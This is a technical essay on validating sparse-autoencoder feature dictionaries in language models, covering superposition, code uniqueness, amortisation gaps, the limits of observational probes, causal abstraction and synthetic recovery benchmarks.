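# Validating an Overcomplete Feature Basis by Prediction and Intervention

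## What an overcomplete feature basis is, and what it would mean to validate one

A neural network computes by passing lists of numbers from layer to layer. In a language model, the list at one point in the computation for one token (a word or a fragment of a word) is called an activation, and it can be treated as a vector with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies the computations inside trained networks, often break this vector into a sum of directions, hoping that each direction stands for one concept. When there are more directions than dimensions, they call the set an overcomplete basis, or a dictionary. They use the word "basis" loosely, because the same activation can be written as many different sums of these directions, and some further criterion is needed to pick out the right one.

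The practical problem starts when someone attaches a meaning to one of the directions. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) described a direction inside a small language model that was active mostly on text in Arabic script. If we then say that the model "uses" the concept of Arabic script, we make several claims at once, and evidence for one may not support another.

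### Where the directions are

The model in that study was a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. A transformer keeps one running vector per token, called the residual stream. Each layer reads the stream and adds its output back to it. Attention layers carry information from earlier tokens' vectors into the current token's vector. Feed-forward layers, or MLPs, work on each token separately. One matrix maps the vector to a new list of numbers, a simple nonlinear function acts on each number separately, and a second matrix maps the result back to the size of the stream. The numbers between the two matrices are the neurons. A common nonlinear function is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

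Before each layer, a normalisation step rescales the stream vector to a standard size, so the layer's input along any one direction also depends on the rest of the vector. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the stream into a score, or logit, for every possible next token.

Researchers fit dictionaries at several of these places. The residual stream holds what all earlier layers have accumulated, whereas the output of an attention or feed-forward layer holds only that component's contribution, as Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) note in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies.

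### Superposition

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to unrelated things. One neuron in the model that Bricken and colleagues studied responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Neurons would otherwise be the obvious units to name, because the nonlinear function acts on them one at a time, which gives the axes of neuron space a special role. The axes of the residual stream have no such role, because rotating the stream and undoing the rotation in every matrix that touches it leaves the network's behaviour unchanged (normalisation aside).

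The best-known explanation is the superposition hypothesis, on which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) shows this happening in a small network. The input x is a list of n invented features, each of which is often zero. A matrix W compresses the list into m dimensions, where m < n, and the network must reconstruct it as x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b), where b is a vector of learned offsets. In one experiment, the network had two dimensions for five features of unequal importance. When the features were always present, it gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

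The pentagon shows the trade in numbers. Its five features, A to E in order, have directions of length 1, each 72 degrees from the next. If only A is active, with value 1, the readings along the five directions are 1 for A, 0.31 for B and E, and −0.81 for C and D. The ReLU removes the negative readings and a small negative offset removes the 0.31s, leaving only A, at a somewhat reduced value. If A and C are active together, each with value 1, their sum is a vector of length 0.62 that points exactly along B, so no calculation on that vector can distinguish "A and C" from "B at 0.62". The scheme still works if features are rarely active, because B alone is then much more likely. When each feature is absent nine times in ten, inputs that contain only B are nine times as common as inputs that contain only A and C. The horizontal axis, along which A lies, resembles a polysemantic neuron because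 all five features change its value.

Real activations have far more dimensions than a plane. In m dimensions, only m directions can be exactly orthogonal, but the number that can be almost orthogonal grows exponentially with m, so interference can stay small as long as few features are active at once. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) sorts the same toy model's solutions by how many of the n features the network effectively represents. Up to m features can have orthogonal directions. Between m and n, the directions have to overlap, and some features are still left out. At n, the network represents every feature.

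These demonstrations use small networks and synthetic data, and Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how much would generalise. They also said they had no satisfactory definition of a feature. "Any function of the input" is too broad, because it would count a mixture of cat and car as a feature, just as it would count cat. "A property that humans understand" is too narrow, because a network might detect a chemical regularity that no chemist has named. They tentatively defined a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, but one cannot check this in the network being studied.

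### Three ways out

In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage and colleagues aimed to list every feature in a model so that they could make claims about the whole model, not just the parts someone had inspected. They wanted to be able to show, for example, that no deception feature takes part in certain circuits. This is a subtler claim than saying the model has no deception feature at all, which they did not aim to show because a model that has to represent the world will probably represent deception too.

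*Toy Models of Superposition* describes three ways to deal with superposition: train models that have none, find an overcomplete basis for an ordinary model after training, or change the model just enough to make such a basis easier to find. Finding the basis afterwards doesn't affect the model's performance, but the drawbacks were clear from the start. Nobody knows how many features to look for, the computation is enormous, and because training is over, nothing pushes the features apart any more.

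The Anthropic group first put considerable effort into training superposition away, but gave up because a network without superposition can still have polysemantic neurons. Bricken and colleagues explain this with a single neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common, mutually exclusive features, each of which calls for a different next token. If the neuron is on for feature A only, the average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it is on for both A and B, the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. The polysemantic neuron gives the lower loss even though the example has no superposition, so a polysemantic neuron is not by itself proof of superposition.

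### The dictionary and the sparse autoencoder

That left the overcomplete basis. In its dictionary-learning form, the proposal about an activation x is

x ≈ b + Σⱼ zⱼ dⱼ

where b is a constant vector, dⱼ is the j-th direction in the dictionary, and zⱼ is how strongly that entry is active on the token in question. Nearly all the zⱼ have to be zero. An entry, with its direction and its activation value, is a latent. The word needs keeping apart from "feature", which means a variable that the network represents and uses; whether a given latent is a feature is the very thing in question. In the main run of the 2023 study, x had 512 numbers, one per neuron, and the dictionary had 4,096 latents.

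Finding the few non-zero zⱼ is hard even for someone who already knows the directions (the exact problem is NP-hard), and here nobody knows them. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a cheap approximation. It is a small network whose encoder estimates the zⱼ in one step and whose decoder rebuilds the activation:

z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = b + Dz

E and D are matrices, c is a vector of offsets, and the columns of D are the directions dⱼ. Training adjusts all of them, over billions of activations, to make the following loss small:

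L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σⱼ zⱼ

The squared term is the reconstruction error. The sum grows with the total activity of the latents, and λ sets its weight relative to the error. The directions must keep a fixed length, or training could shrink every zⱼ and lengthen the dⱼ to match. Bricken and colleagues preferred this weak algorithm partly because a stronger one might recover structure that the network itself cannot access.

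The penalty also shrinks the values of latents that should be active. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by dropping the penalty and using a TopK rule, which keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) uses a design called JumpReLU, in which each latent has its own learned threshold. Values below the threshold become zero, values above it pass unchanged, and the penalty counts the active latents instead of adding up their values. Most papers report the average of this count over tokens as L0.

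A transcoder is similar to an SAE, but it approximates a layer's computation instead of reconstructing an activation. It is trained to reproduce a feed-forward layer's output from that layer's input, using a sparse dictionary. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) used transcoders to trace computations through MLPs in a way that does not depend on a particular input. Whether transcoders improve on the original neurons is disputed; *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) describes many transcoder features as "neurons in disguise" in its subtitle.

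The SAE loss is computed from the activation alone, not from what the network does with it afterwards. The latents might therefore reflect patterns in the training text that don't affect the network's output. But because training the dictionary didn't use that output, it can serve as independent evidence about the latents.

A low loss does not validate a dictionary either. Gao and colleagues point out that an SAE with unlimited latents, spread densely over the whole space, could reconstruct every activation perfectly with one latent active at a time. It would be sparse and accurate but have no structure. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that reconstruction alone cannot reliably separate two features that always occur together.

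SAEs became popular in 2023, when the Arabic-script study and *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* appeared. The latents in the second paper scored higher on automated measures of interpretability than directions from alternative methods. Researchers trained larger SAEs the following year. Gao and colleagues trained a dictionary of 16 million latents on GPT-4 activations, and they mention an Anthropic dictionary of 34 million latents, of which only 12 million were ever active. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) still uses an SAE, with TopK to avoid the shrinkage that the older penalty causes.

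### Four claims about one latent

Someone who says that the model "uses" the concept of Arabic script may mean that the latent has a clean description, that it predicts the model's behaviour, that changing it changes behaviour in line with the description, or that the dictionary omits nothing relevant. Lamsiyah and colleagues similarly distinguish between recovering a known structure, describing a latent, identifying the computation and being useful for a task, and they stress that success at one does not imply success at another.

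The label "Arabic script" describes the latent fairly well, though incompletely. Bricken and colleagues scored every token by how much more likely it was in Arabic script than in text at large. Over 40 million tokens, the correlation between the latent and this score is 0.74. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active. That share rises to 98% where the latent's value exceeds 5 and falls to 25% where the latent is barely active. The latent also misses some Arabic script, such as some instances of the prefix "al-", and a different latent is active in exactly those places.

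Predicting behaviour means predicting the model's output. Multiplying the latent's direction through the remaining matrices gives an estimate of which next tokens it favours, which are Arabic characters and fragments of them. Across the whole dictionary, the team gave the language model Claude a description based only on when a latent was active and asked it which output tokens that latent should promote. Claude was right 74% of the time, against 58% for neurons and 50% for guessing. Such successes need careful interpretation because Arabic text usually continues in Arabic, so anything that tracks the script will predict Arabic tokens, whether or not the network uses that signal. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore want predictions from latents compared with those of a probe, a simple classifier trained on the original activations with the same labels.

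Testing whether the latent affects the model's output requires changing the latent. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) states, "Activation evidence alone does not establish causal contribution." Bricken and colleagues set the latent to zero throughout a text and ran the rest of the model. In one short passage, the predictions of all the Arabic tokens got worse, while the prediction of a full stop got better. They also fixed the latent at its highest observed value while the model continued the series 1, 2, 3 up to 10, and the generated text matched the latent's description. The match matters because an edit that merely damaged the model would also have an effect. These results show how the model behaves when edited, but concluding that the unedited model works the same way requires further argument.

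No result on a single latent can establish that a dictionary is complete. Several other latents respond to Arabic script, so finding one of them does not reveal everything the model represents about the script. To test the dictionary as a whole, Bricken and colleagues replaced the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and measured how much worse the model predicted text. The increase in loss was 21% of what deleting the layer would cause, which they report as 79% of the loss recovered. A dictionary of 131,072 latents recovered 94.5%.

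Such percentages make the dictionary look better than it is when the baseline is a broken model. The 16-million-latent SAE of Gao and colleagues scores 98.2% on this kind of measure, but GPT-4 with that SAE spliced in predicts text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. Neither number shows what the SAE leaves out.

### Why top examples are not enough

Researchers usually name a latent by collecting the texts on which it is most active and looking for what they share. This provides evidence only about the latent's description. Collecting more examples cannot fix this, because the procedure doesn't involve examining the model's output, changing anything inside the model, or accounting for what the other latents do.

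The sentences that activate a feature most strongly are weak evidence even for its description. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) examined neuron 221 in the last layer of BERT, an early language model from Google. The neuron's top sentences in each of three datasets, taken alone, suggested a clear concept. In questions from the website Quora, they asked about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, they opened with a date. In novels, they described people pulling things out of pockets and briefcases.

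The team then had annotators look for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were top examples or a random draw. Both annotators found a pattern for 80% of 25 neurons, 82% of 33 directions chosen at random, and 14% of 29 random sets of sentences. The samples are small, and SAE latents, unlike BERT's neurons, are inactive on most tokens. Still, the result shows that top examples can share a pattern even when the direction was chosen at random, though it does not show that latents are meaningless.

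Part of the remedy takes little effort. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing a description on several datasets. Bricken and colleagues sampled texts from the whole range of a latent's values, because many polysemantic neurons appear to respond to one concept at their highest values but respond to several at lower ones. A description can also fail by being too broad. Gao and colleagues cite a unit that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "the word stop" covers all of these cases and received a high score from an automated grader, but it also wrongly predicts activity on every other "stop".

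## What observation and intervention can establish in principle

An SAE gives only one of the many sums that could make up an activation. If another sum is just as sparse and fits just as well, the latents being described may be an arbitrary choice. Mathematicians worked out when this can happen long before researchers trained SAEs on language models.

### When a sparse code is unique

The spark of a dictionary is the size of its smallest linearly dependent set of directions. If we already know the dictionary D, and k is less than half its spark, then an activation has at most one code with k or fewer active latents. To see why, suppose two different codes, z and z′, each have at most k active latents and produce the same activation. Then D(z − z′) = 0, so some set of at most 2k directions is linearly dependent. This is impossible, because 2k is less than the spark. *Sparsity-Aware Learning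 and Compressed Sensing* (2012) derives the practical form of this result, which is that a code with fewer active latents than half the spark is the sparsest possible code for its activation.

The five directions of the toy model's pentagon lie in a plane, so any three are linearly dependent, but no two are parallel. The spark is therefore 3, and the guarantee covers only codes with one active latent. "A and C" has two, so the guarantee does not prevent it from coinciding with "B at 0.62".

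Computing the spark of a large dictionary would mean searching through combinations of its directions, so the usual substitute is the coherence μ, the largest absolute cosine between any two of them. Suppose p directions of length 1 cancel in a weighted sum, and look at the one with the largest weight. The other p − 1 have to cancel it, and each can contribute at most μ times that weight along it, so (p − 1)μ must be at least 1. The spark is therefore at least 1 + 1/μ, and a code is unique whenever

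k < ½(1 + 1/μ)

With a coherence of 0.1, the right-hand side is 5.5, so the guarantee covers at most five active latents. The condition can be stricter than necessary, because the spark can be much larger than 1 + 1/μ. In *Optimally sparse representation in general (nonorthogonal) dictionaries via ℓ1 minimization*, Donoho and Elad (2003) studied how to find the sparsest code in any dictionary, whereas earlier work had considered a special case.

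Real dictionaries fall outside the guarantee. Packing n directions into m dimensions forces some of them to overlap, and the Welch bound, which *Deterministic Sensing Matrices in Compressive Sensing* states, gives the lowest coherence that any such set could have:

μ ≥ √((n − m) / (m(n − 1)))

For 4,096 latents in 512 dimensions, the size of the 2023 dictionary with the Arabic-script latent, the bound is 0.041, and even the best arrangement would guarantee uniqueness only up to 12 active latents. Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs that Google DeepMind released in 2024, includes a dictionary of 16,384 latents for a residual stream of 2,304 dimensions. Its L0 is about 71, but the lowest possible coherence at that size would guarantee uniqueness only up to 26 active latents. Learned dictionaries have much higher coherence than the best arrangement, because large ones tend to split one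 latent into several with similar directions. A single pair with a cosine of 0.5 reduces the guarantee to one active latent.

The codes of real SAEs may still be unique, because coherence depends on the worst pair in the dictionary and most activations don't involve that pair. Compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, gives a weaker condition for dictionaries in which every small group of directions is nearly orthogonal. It requires the number of dimensions to exceed roughly k log(n/k). For the Gemma Scope dictionary, that is about 390, well below the 2,304 dimensions available, but this figure leaves out a constant factor in the theorem. Near-duplicate latents also violate the assumption of near-orthogonality. The theory therefore neither guarantees nor rules out unique codes at this scale, and it mostly concerns exact sums, whereas an SAE leaves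 a reconstruction error.

Choosing the sparsest code also assumes that the network's actual code is the sparsest one. If A and C are both active in the pentagon, the sparsest code is B alone, which is wrong even though it is the only possible code with one active latent.

### Recovering the dictionary as well

An SAE has to learn the directions as well as the codes. Hillar and Sommer (2011) proved in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* that this harder problem can also have a unique answer. They assume that every sample is an exact sum of at most k directions from a fixed dictionary, and that no two different codes of that sparsity give the same sample. Given enough samples, any other dictionary of the same size that reproduces them all with equally sparse codes must be the original one, apart from the order and scaling of its entries. An SAE that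 met these conditions would have found the true directions, however it was trained.

The argument is easiest to see when each sample has two active latents. Samples that combine A and B fill one plane, and samples that combine A and C fill another. Any alternative dictionary has to produce the same planes, and because they meet only along A, it has to contain A too. If A never occurred without B, there would be no second plane and no way to separate A from B.

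One version of the theorem requires k + 1 random samples for every possible set of k active latents. With 4,096 latents, ten of them active, that is about 4 × 10³⁰ samples, while SAE training uses billions. Hillar and Sommer say that experiments succeed with less data than their bounds require, at least under moderate compression, and leave open how much lower the bounds could be. But natural text won't contain every combination of concepts, however much of it one collects.

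SAE training departs from the theorem in other ways. The theorem requires the rival dictionary to have the same number of entries as the true one, but nobody knows how many features a language model has. It also requires exact samples. Hillar and Sommer expected noisy versions of the result to hold but did not prove them. Finally, the theorem does not show that training will reach a dictionary that reproduces the data.

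Hillar and Sommer describe an example in which researchers compressed small patches of natural images with a random matrix and learned a dictionary from the compressed data. The dictionary's entries looked like noise, but the codes were correct, since correlating them with the original patches recovered the edge-like patterns that dictionary learning usually finds in photographs. Hillar and Sommer concluded that visible structure should not be the only criterion of success. It follows that an SAE direction with no obvious meaning could still be right.

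### What a one-step encoder can miss

Even with a perfect dictionary, an SAE's one-step encoder may produce the wrong code. The amortisation gap is the difference between the encoder's code and the best sparse code for the same activation. The name comes from statistics, where "amortising" means learning one function to use for every case instead of solving each case separately.

O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, proved that the amortisation gap cannot be zero for an encoder that must handle all sparse codes with two or more active latents, even where recovery is possible according to compressed sensing theory. They illustrated the theorem with three latents in two dimensions, a case small enough to check by hand.

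Suppose three directions, A, B and C, lie 120 degrees apart in a plane, and at most two are active at once, never with negative values. Every activation then has exactly one code. The encoder should output A = 1 when A is active alone at 1, at the point (1, 0), and when A is active at 1 together with B or C at 1, at the points (0.5, 0.87) and (0.5, −0.87). Before the ReLU, the encoder's value for A is a linear function of the two coordinates plus an offset, and the only such function that equals 1 at all three points is the constant 1. That encoder would output A = 1 on every input, including those that contain only B. A correct encoder needs a different linear function on each side of A, which a single ReLU cannot provide.

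O'Neill and colleagues describe two remedies. One keeps the SAE's dictionary but searches for the best code separately for each activation, and the other uses an encoder with more layers. According to *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026), more layers eliminate the gap only if the encoder is expressive enough and trained well enough to find an optimal code every time.

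The best sparse code may not always be the right one to look for, because a search can find a code that no single neuron could read. The 2023 study used a weak encoder because of this concern. The theorem also covers every possible sparse code, while a network may use only a small, convenient subset of them. The theorem still establishes that an inactive latent is ambiguous evidence, since its direction may be absent from the activation or the encoder may have missed it.

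### Why natural inputs do not fix causal effects

Suppose we have solved these problems and have the right directions and codes. We could record every latent and output over a vast amount of text and still not know what would happen if we changed one latent.

Suppose an activation has two coordinates, h₁ and h₂, that are equal on every natural input, and three networks output h₁, h₂ and 2h₁ − h₂ respectively. On natural inputs the three outputs are identical, and so are their correlations with h₁, so more natural text cannot distinguish the networks. Raising h₁ by a small amount while holding h₂ fixed does distinguish them, because the first network's output rises by that amount, the second's does not change, and the third's rises by twice that amount.

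Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, turned this into a general result about SAE latents. Researchers often select latents by how closely their activity follows some behaviour, and then ablate or steer them. Write H for the activation, F(H) for the model's output (such as the log-probability of an answer) and Δ(H) for the edit that an intervention adds to the activation. The quantity of interest is the edit's first-order effect, averaged over prompts:

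α = E[Δ(H) · ∇F(H)]

The gradient ∇F gives how fast the output changes along each coordinate, so α estimates the intervention's effect by treating the output as linear near each prompt.

Their Proposition 1 states that if the average edit lies even partly outside the span of the observed differences, meaning the directions that can be built from differences between observed activations, then observational data are compatible with every value of α, positive, negative or zero. This is because one can add ζ · (x − x₁) to the output function, where ζ is a direction at right angles to all the observed differences and x₁ is an activation from the data. The added term is zero on the data, but it adds ζ to the gradient everywhere. In the example with two coordinates, the observed differences all lie along (1, 1), so ζ can be any multiple t of (1, −1). The output becomes h₁ + t(h₁ − h₂), and t = 0,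 −1 and 1 give the three networks.

The proposition applies to any statistic that depends only on activations and outputs, such as a correlation, a difference in means or a probe coefficient, so a better statistic wouldn't help.

The proof needs a class of functions in which one can always add a linear term. A trained network is not an arbitrary function, so the proof may allow too many alternatives. Assuming that the network is smooth doesn't exclude them, because adding a linear term doesn't change how fast the gradient changes. To exclude them, one would need to know something more specific about the function.

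A better objection is that the span grows with the data. Guo and colleagues had at most eleven prompts in any one evaluation group. Eleven prompts span at most ten dimensions, and almost any edit will move the activation outside them. A large and varied corpus might span the whole activation space, and the proposition would then not apply. A weaker form of the problem would remain. If h₁ and h₂ differ only rarely and slightly, those differences are the only evidence of which coordinate matters, and a large edit can still push the activation into a region that the corpus never reaches.

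### Three reasons why a probe misjudges an intervention

People do use observational scores to guess at causal effects, and Guo and colleagues worked out exactly how the guess goes wrong. Their probe is a linear regression that predicts the model's output from a reading of the activation, such as its value along a latent's direction. The regression slope, multiplied by the average change that the edit makes to that reading, gives the probe-implied change ρ. Their Theorem 1 states that

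ρ − α = S + C − R

where S is the Stein residual, C is the omitted-variable term and R is the edit-gradient covariance. The equation is exact. It holds for finite samples and doesn't assume that the network is linear.

The Stein residual arises because a regression fits a straight line to the data, whereas the gradient is the slope at each point. Let x be −1 or 1 with equal probability, and let the output be x³. The line through the two points has slope 1, but the curve's slope is 3 at both. For an edit that adds 1 to x, the probe implies a change of 1 and the first-order effect is 3, so the Stein residual is −2. The residual disappears if the output is linear in the activation. By Stein's identity, it also disappears if the activations are Gaussian with variation in every direction.

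The omitted-variable term arises because, on natural inputs, other variables change along with the one the probe reads. In the network whose output is h₂, a probe on h₁ has a slope of 1 because h₂ rises whenever h₁ does. Editing h₁ alone has no effect, so the omitted-variable term accounts for the whole gap of 1. For the output 2h₁ − h₂, the same probe underestimates the effect of the edit, and the term is −1. In a language model, the omitted variable can also be the same latent at an earlier token. If a latent is active only earlier in the prompt, a probe that reads only the last token predicts no change from ablating it, even if the ablation alters the answer.

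The edit-gradient covariance matters when the size of the edit differs from prompt to prompt. Steering adds the same vector on every prompt, so the covariance is zero. Ablation removes the latent's value, which varies, and the model may be more sensitive on prompts where that value is large. Let x be 0 or 2 with equal probability, let the output be x²/4, and let the ablation set x to zero. The average edit is −1 and the regression slope is ½, so the change predicted from the probe is −½. But the gradient is 0 where x = 0 and 1 where x = 2, so the first-order effect averages to −1. The covariance is −½, which is the difference between the two.

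The last example also shows a weakness in α. Ablation changes the output from 1 to 0 on half the inputs and leaves it unchanged on the rest, so the true average effect is −½, as the probe implied. The gradient overestimates the size of this effect because the curve flattens as x falls. Theorem 1 measures the probe's error against the first-order effect, which can be less accurate than the probe for a large edit to a strongly curved function. Guo and colleagues therefore say that one has to evaluate a large edit at its actual size, although on the language models they studied the gradient predicted the direction of single-latent ablation effects far more often than the probe did.

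An observer who has only activations and outputs must infer how the network would respond in directions in which the data never vary. Someone with the weights can compute those responses from the network itself, because one backward pass per prompt gives the slope in every direction, including the slope along h₁ with h₂ held fixed. The non-identification result therefore doesn't prevent the study of an open model, but it still applies to anyone who ranks latents by correlation alone, even if they have the weights.

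### When several explanations pass the same causal test

Measuring causal effects still does not establish which description of the computation is right. For example, a small network can compute whether two binary inputs, a and b, differ. It has two hidden neurons, h₁ = ReLU(a + b) and h₂ = ReLU(a + b − 1), and outputs 1 if h₁ − 2h₂ is greater than ½. The hidden activations (h₁, h₂) are (0, 0) when both inputs are 0, (1, 0) when exactly one is 1, and (2, 1) when both are 1.

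On one account, the first neuron detects whether at least one input is 1, the second detects whether both are, and the output step combines the two facts into "at least one, but not both". We can test this by patching, which means replacing either neuron's value with the value it takes on another input. The output matches the account's prediction in every case.

On another account, the hidden layer already contains the answer, along the direction (1, −2). The reading h₁ − 2h₂ is 0, 1 and 0 for the three hidden states, so it is 1 exactly when the inputs differ. If we patch in the component along this direction from another input, the output always becomes the correct answer for that other input. This account also passes all its tests, but it places the decisive step before the hidden layer's output, while the first account places it after. A dictionary with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and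 (1, −2) would be overcomplete for this plane, and patching would support the label on each of its three latents.

Patching can still refute incorrect accounts. If the first neuron carried the value of a, then copying its activation from the input (0, 1) to the input (0, 0) should change nothing, because a is 0 in both. But the output changes from 0 to 1.

Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for this kind of ambiguity systematically. They trained networks on simple logical functions and kept them small enough to enumerate every candidate explanation. Several subnetworks reproduced the behaviour of the whole network, and a single subnetwork had several valid interpretations. When they started from a proposed algorithm and looked for it in the network, they found several algorithms that matched the same network under intervention, and single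 algorithms that matched it in several places. Large models are too big for this kind of enumeration, so it is unknown how often the ambiguity occurs in them.

Causal abstraction is a formal theory of when a network implements an algorithm. It requires a map from the network's internal states to the algorithm's variables, such that swapping a variable's value between two inputs has the same effect in both systems. Most researchers use linear maps, but the definition also allows nonlinear ones. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that with unrestricted maps, and under assumptions Sutter and colleagues consider reasonable, any network can be matched to any algorithm. Roughly, as long as the internal state still distinguishes one input from another, a powerful enough map can compute the algorithm itself. In one experiment, they matched untrained,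 randomly initialised language models to an algorithm for working out who receives an object in a sentence, and the match under intervention was perfect.

Dictionaries avoid the most extreme form of this problem, because steering or patching a latent moves the activation along one fixed direction, so the map can't be elaborate. But that restriction assumes something about how networks store information, and passing the test doesn't establish the assumption. Sutter and colleagues similarly argue that causal abstraction needs to be combined with assumptions about encoding. They see no principled way to decide how complex a map may be in exchange for a better match. The two-neuron network shows that more than one explanation can remain even when maps are required to be linear.

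One reply is to require more of an explanation than a match on the inputs used to find it. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) argue in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that the question of what a system computes is best studied together with generalisation and prediction. A map that has only memorised its answers should then fail on new inputs. But both accounts of the small network would pass, because they are correct on every input it can receive.

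Méloux and colleagues also consider dropping the requirement that an explanation be unique. On this pragmatic view, an explanation need only predict the network's behaviour or let someone control it, and two explanations that do so equally well are both acceptable. That is a reasonable standard for steering, where we could use either account of the small network to work out which edit flips the answer. It works much less well for the claim that Elhage and colleagues hoped to support, that no deception feature takes part in a given circuit. If one explanation of the circuit contains such a feature and another doesn't, and both pass every test, the tests have not supported the claim.

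## Experiments where the true features are known

Nobody has a list of the features in a language model, so every check of a latent in one is indirect. Researchers can avoid this problem by making their own activations. They choose the feature directions, decide when each feature is active, add up the active ones, and train an SAE on only the sums. They can then check whether the SAE found the right directions and whether each latent is active when its feature is. If a network takes these activations as input, they can also edit a latent and check whether the output changes as it would if the feature itself had changed.

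### Scoring a learned direction

The usual score compares directions only. For a true feature with direction fᵢ, it is the cosine between fᵢ and the closest direction in the dictionary:

recovery(fᵢ) = maxⱼ (fᵢ · dⱼ) / (‖fᵢ‖ ‖dⱼ‖)

A score of 1 means that some latent points in exactly the same direction as the feature. Lower scores are informative only when compared with chance, because the best match in a large dictionary scores well above zero even if the dictionary's directions are random. Among 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the closest one to any given feature typically has a cosine of about 0.34 with it. Researchers usually count a feature as recovered if its score is at least 0.8 or 0.9, although a latent with a score of 0.8 points 37 degrees away from the feature.

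The score doesn't depend on the encoder, so a latent can have a perfect score and still be inactive whenever its feature is present, or be active when the feature is absent. The results also depend on which version of the score is used. Some versions take the absolute value of the cosine, so a latent that points in the opposite direction from a feature counts as a match. Some let one latent match several features, while others pair each latent with at most one.

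### A test with 3,200 features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, drew 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions and made each activation from about 20 of them. Earlier synthetic tests typically had about twice as many features as dimensions, a much lower ratio than in the dictionaries that people fit to language models. To help the SAEs, Korznikov and colleagues matched their settings to the data, with 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20.

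They compared four designs: TopK and JumpReLU, both described earlier, BatchTopK, and Matryoshka SAEs. BatchTopK keeps the largest values across a whole batch of activations, so the number of active latents can vary from one activation to the next. A Matryoshka SAE has a nested dictionary, in which the first few latents must reconstruct the activation on their own, then a larger group must, and so on.

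When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while the other three designs recovered almost none. With BatchTopK, for example, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a score above 0.8. Yet these three designs still explained about 67% of the variance in the activations, which many people would accept as a reasonable reconstruction.

This failure differs from the non-uniqueness discussed above. The data contain no noise, so the true directions with the right codes would explain all of the variance. The three SAEs had therefore settled on a worse dictionary, not a different one that was just as good. Nobody could have learned from the 67% alone that this dictionary had almost nothing to do with the true features. Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its strict limit on every activation, which leaves training less room to find other solutions.

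In the second version of the test, features varied in frequency, from about one activation in 16 for the most common to about one in 300,000 for the rarest. All four designs now explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the features, and the other three recovered only 7–9% each. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common.

The frequencies explain how a dictionary can miss most features and still reconstruct well. A feature's contribution to the average error is roughly proportional to how often it appears, so the rarest features contribute about 1/20,000 as much as the most common ones. With this distribution, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature activity, and the most common 43% account for nearly 99%. Learning the rest therefore reduces an SAE's error by almost nothing, so training does little to make the SAE represent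 a rare feature, even an important one such as a feature for deception.

Korznikov and colleagues argue that a more realistic test would only be harder, because real features, unlike theirs, are not independent. But their test may be harder than the real task in one respect. It provides exactly 100 dimensions, about as many as the compressed-sensing rule from the previous section requires, whereas the Gemma Scope dictionary had several times the required number. That comparison uses the number of latents, however, and the true number of features in Gemma could be much larger.

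*Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (2026) reports an even worse result from a smaller toy model with 500 features in 64 dimensions, 50 of them causal. None of 24 SAE runs recovered any of the 50, even when a cosine of 0.3 counted as a match. This is suspiciously low, because among 300 random directions in 64 dimensions, at least one will have a cosine above 0.3 with a given feature about 90% of the time. Unless the dictionaries were very small, zero recall probably reflects how the test selected or matched latents, so it is weak evidence about SAEs.

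### When the direction is right but the latent is inactive

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) tests whether latents with the right direction also respond to their features. It is a single-author preprint about a toy model, and its main audit used one training run per SAE, so its exact rates may not hold in other settings.

The network comes from *Toy Models of Superposition*. It has 8 dimensions and 32 features of decreasing importance, each absent 95% of the time. It represented the 22 most important features and dropped the other ten. Bal trained two TopK SAEs on its activations, each with 128 latents, using k = 4 for one and k = 13 for the other. The Choice of k = 13 was deliberately bad, since an average input contains fewer than two active features.

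For each represented feature, Bal found the latent with the highest absolute cosine and tested it on inputs that contained only that feature. The test encodes the activation, sets the matched latent to zero, decodes the result and passes it through the network's output stage. The ablation specificity is

(average fall in the feature's own output) / (average absolute change in the other outputs)

A ratio near 1 means that the ablation affected the target no more than anything else. Ablating a latent that is inactive on every test input changes nothing, so Bal assigns it a specificity of zero and calls it causally inert.

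With k = 4, all 22 features had a match with a cosine of at least 0.9, and 2 of the 22 matched latents were inert. With k = 13, 18 features had such a match, and 3 of the matched latents were inert. The median specificity was 134 for the SAE with k = 4 and 68 for the one with k = 13. The inert latents matched their features very closely, with cosines between 0.986 and 0.9998.

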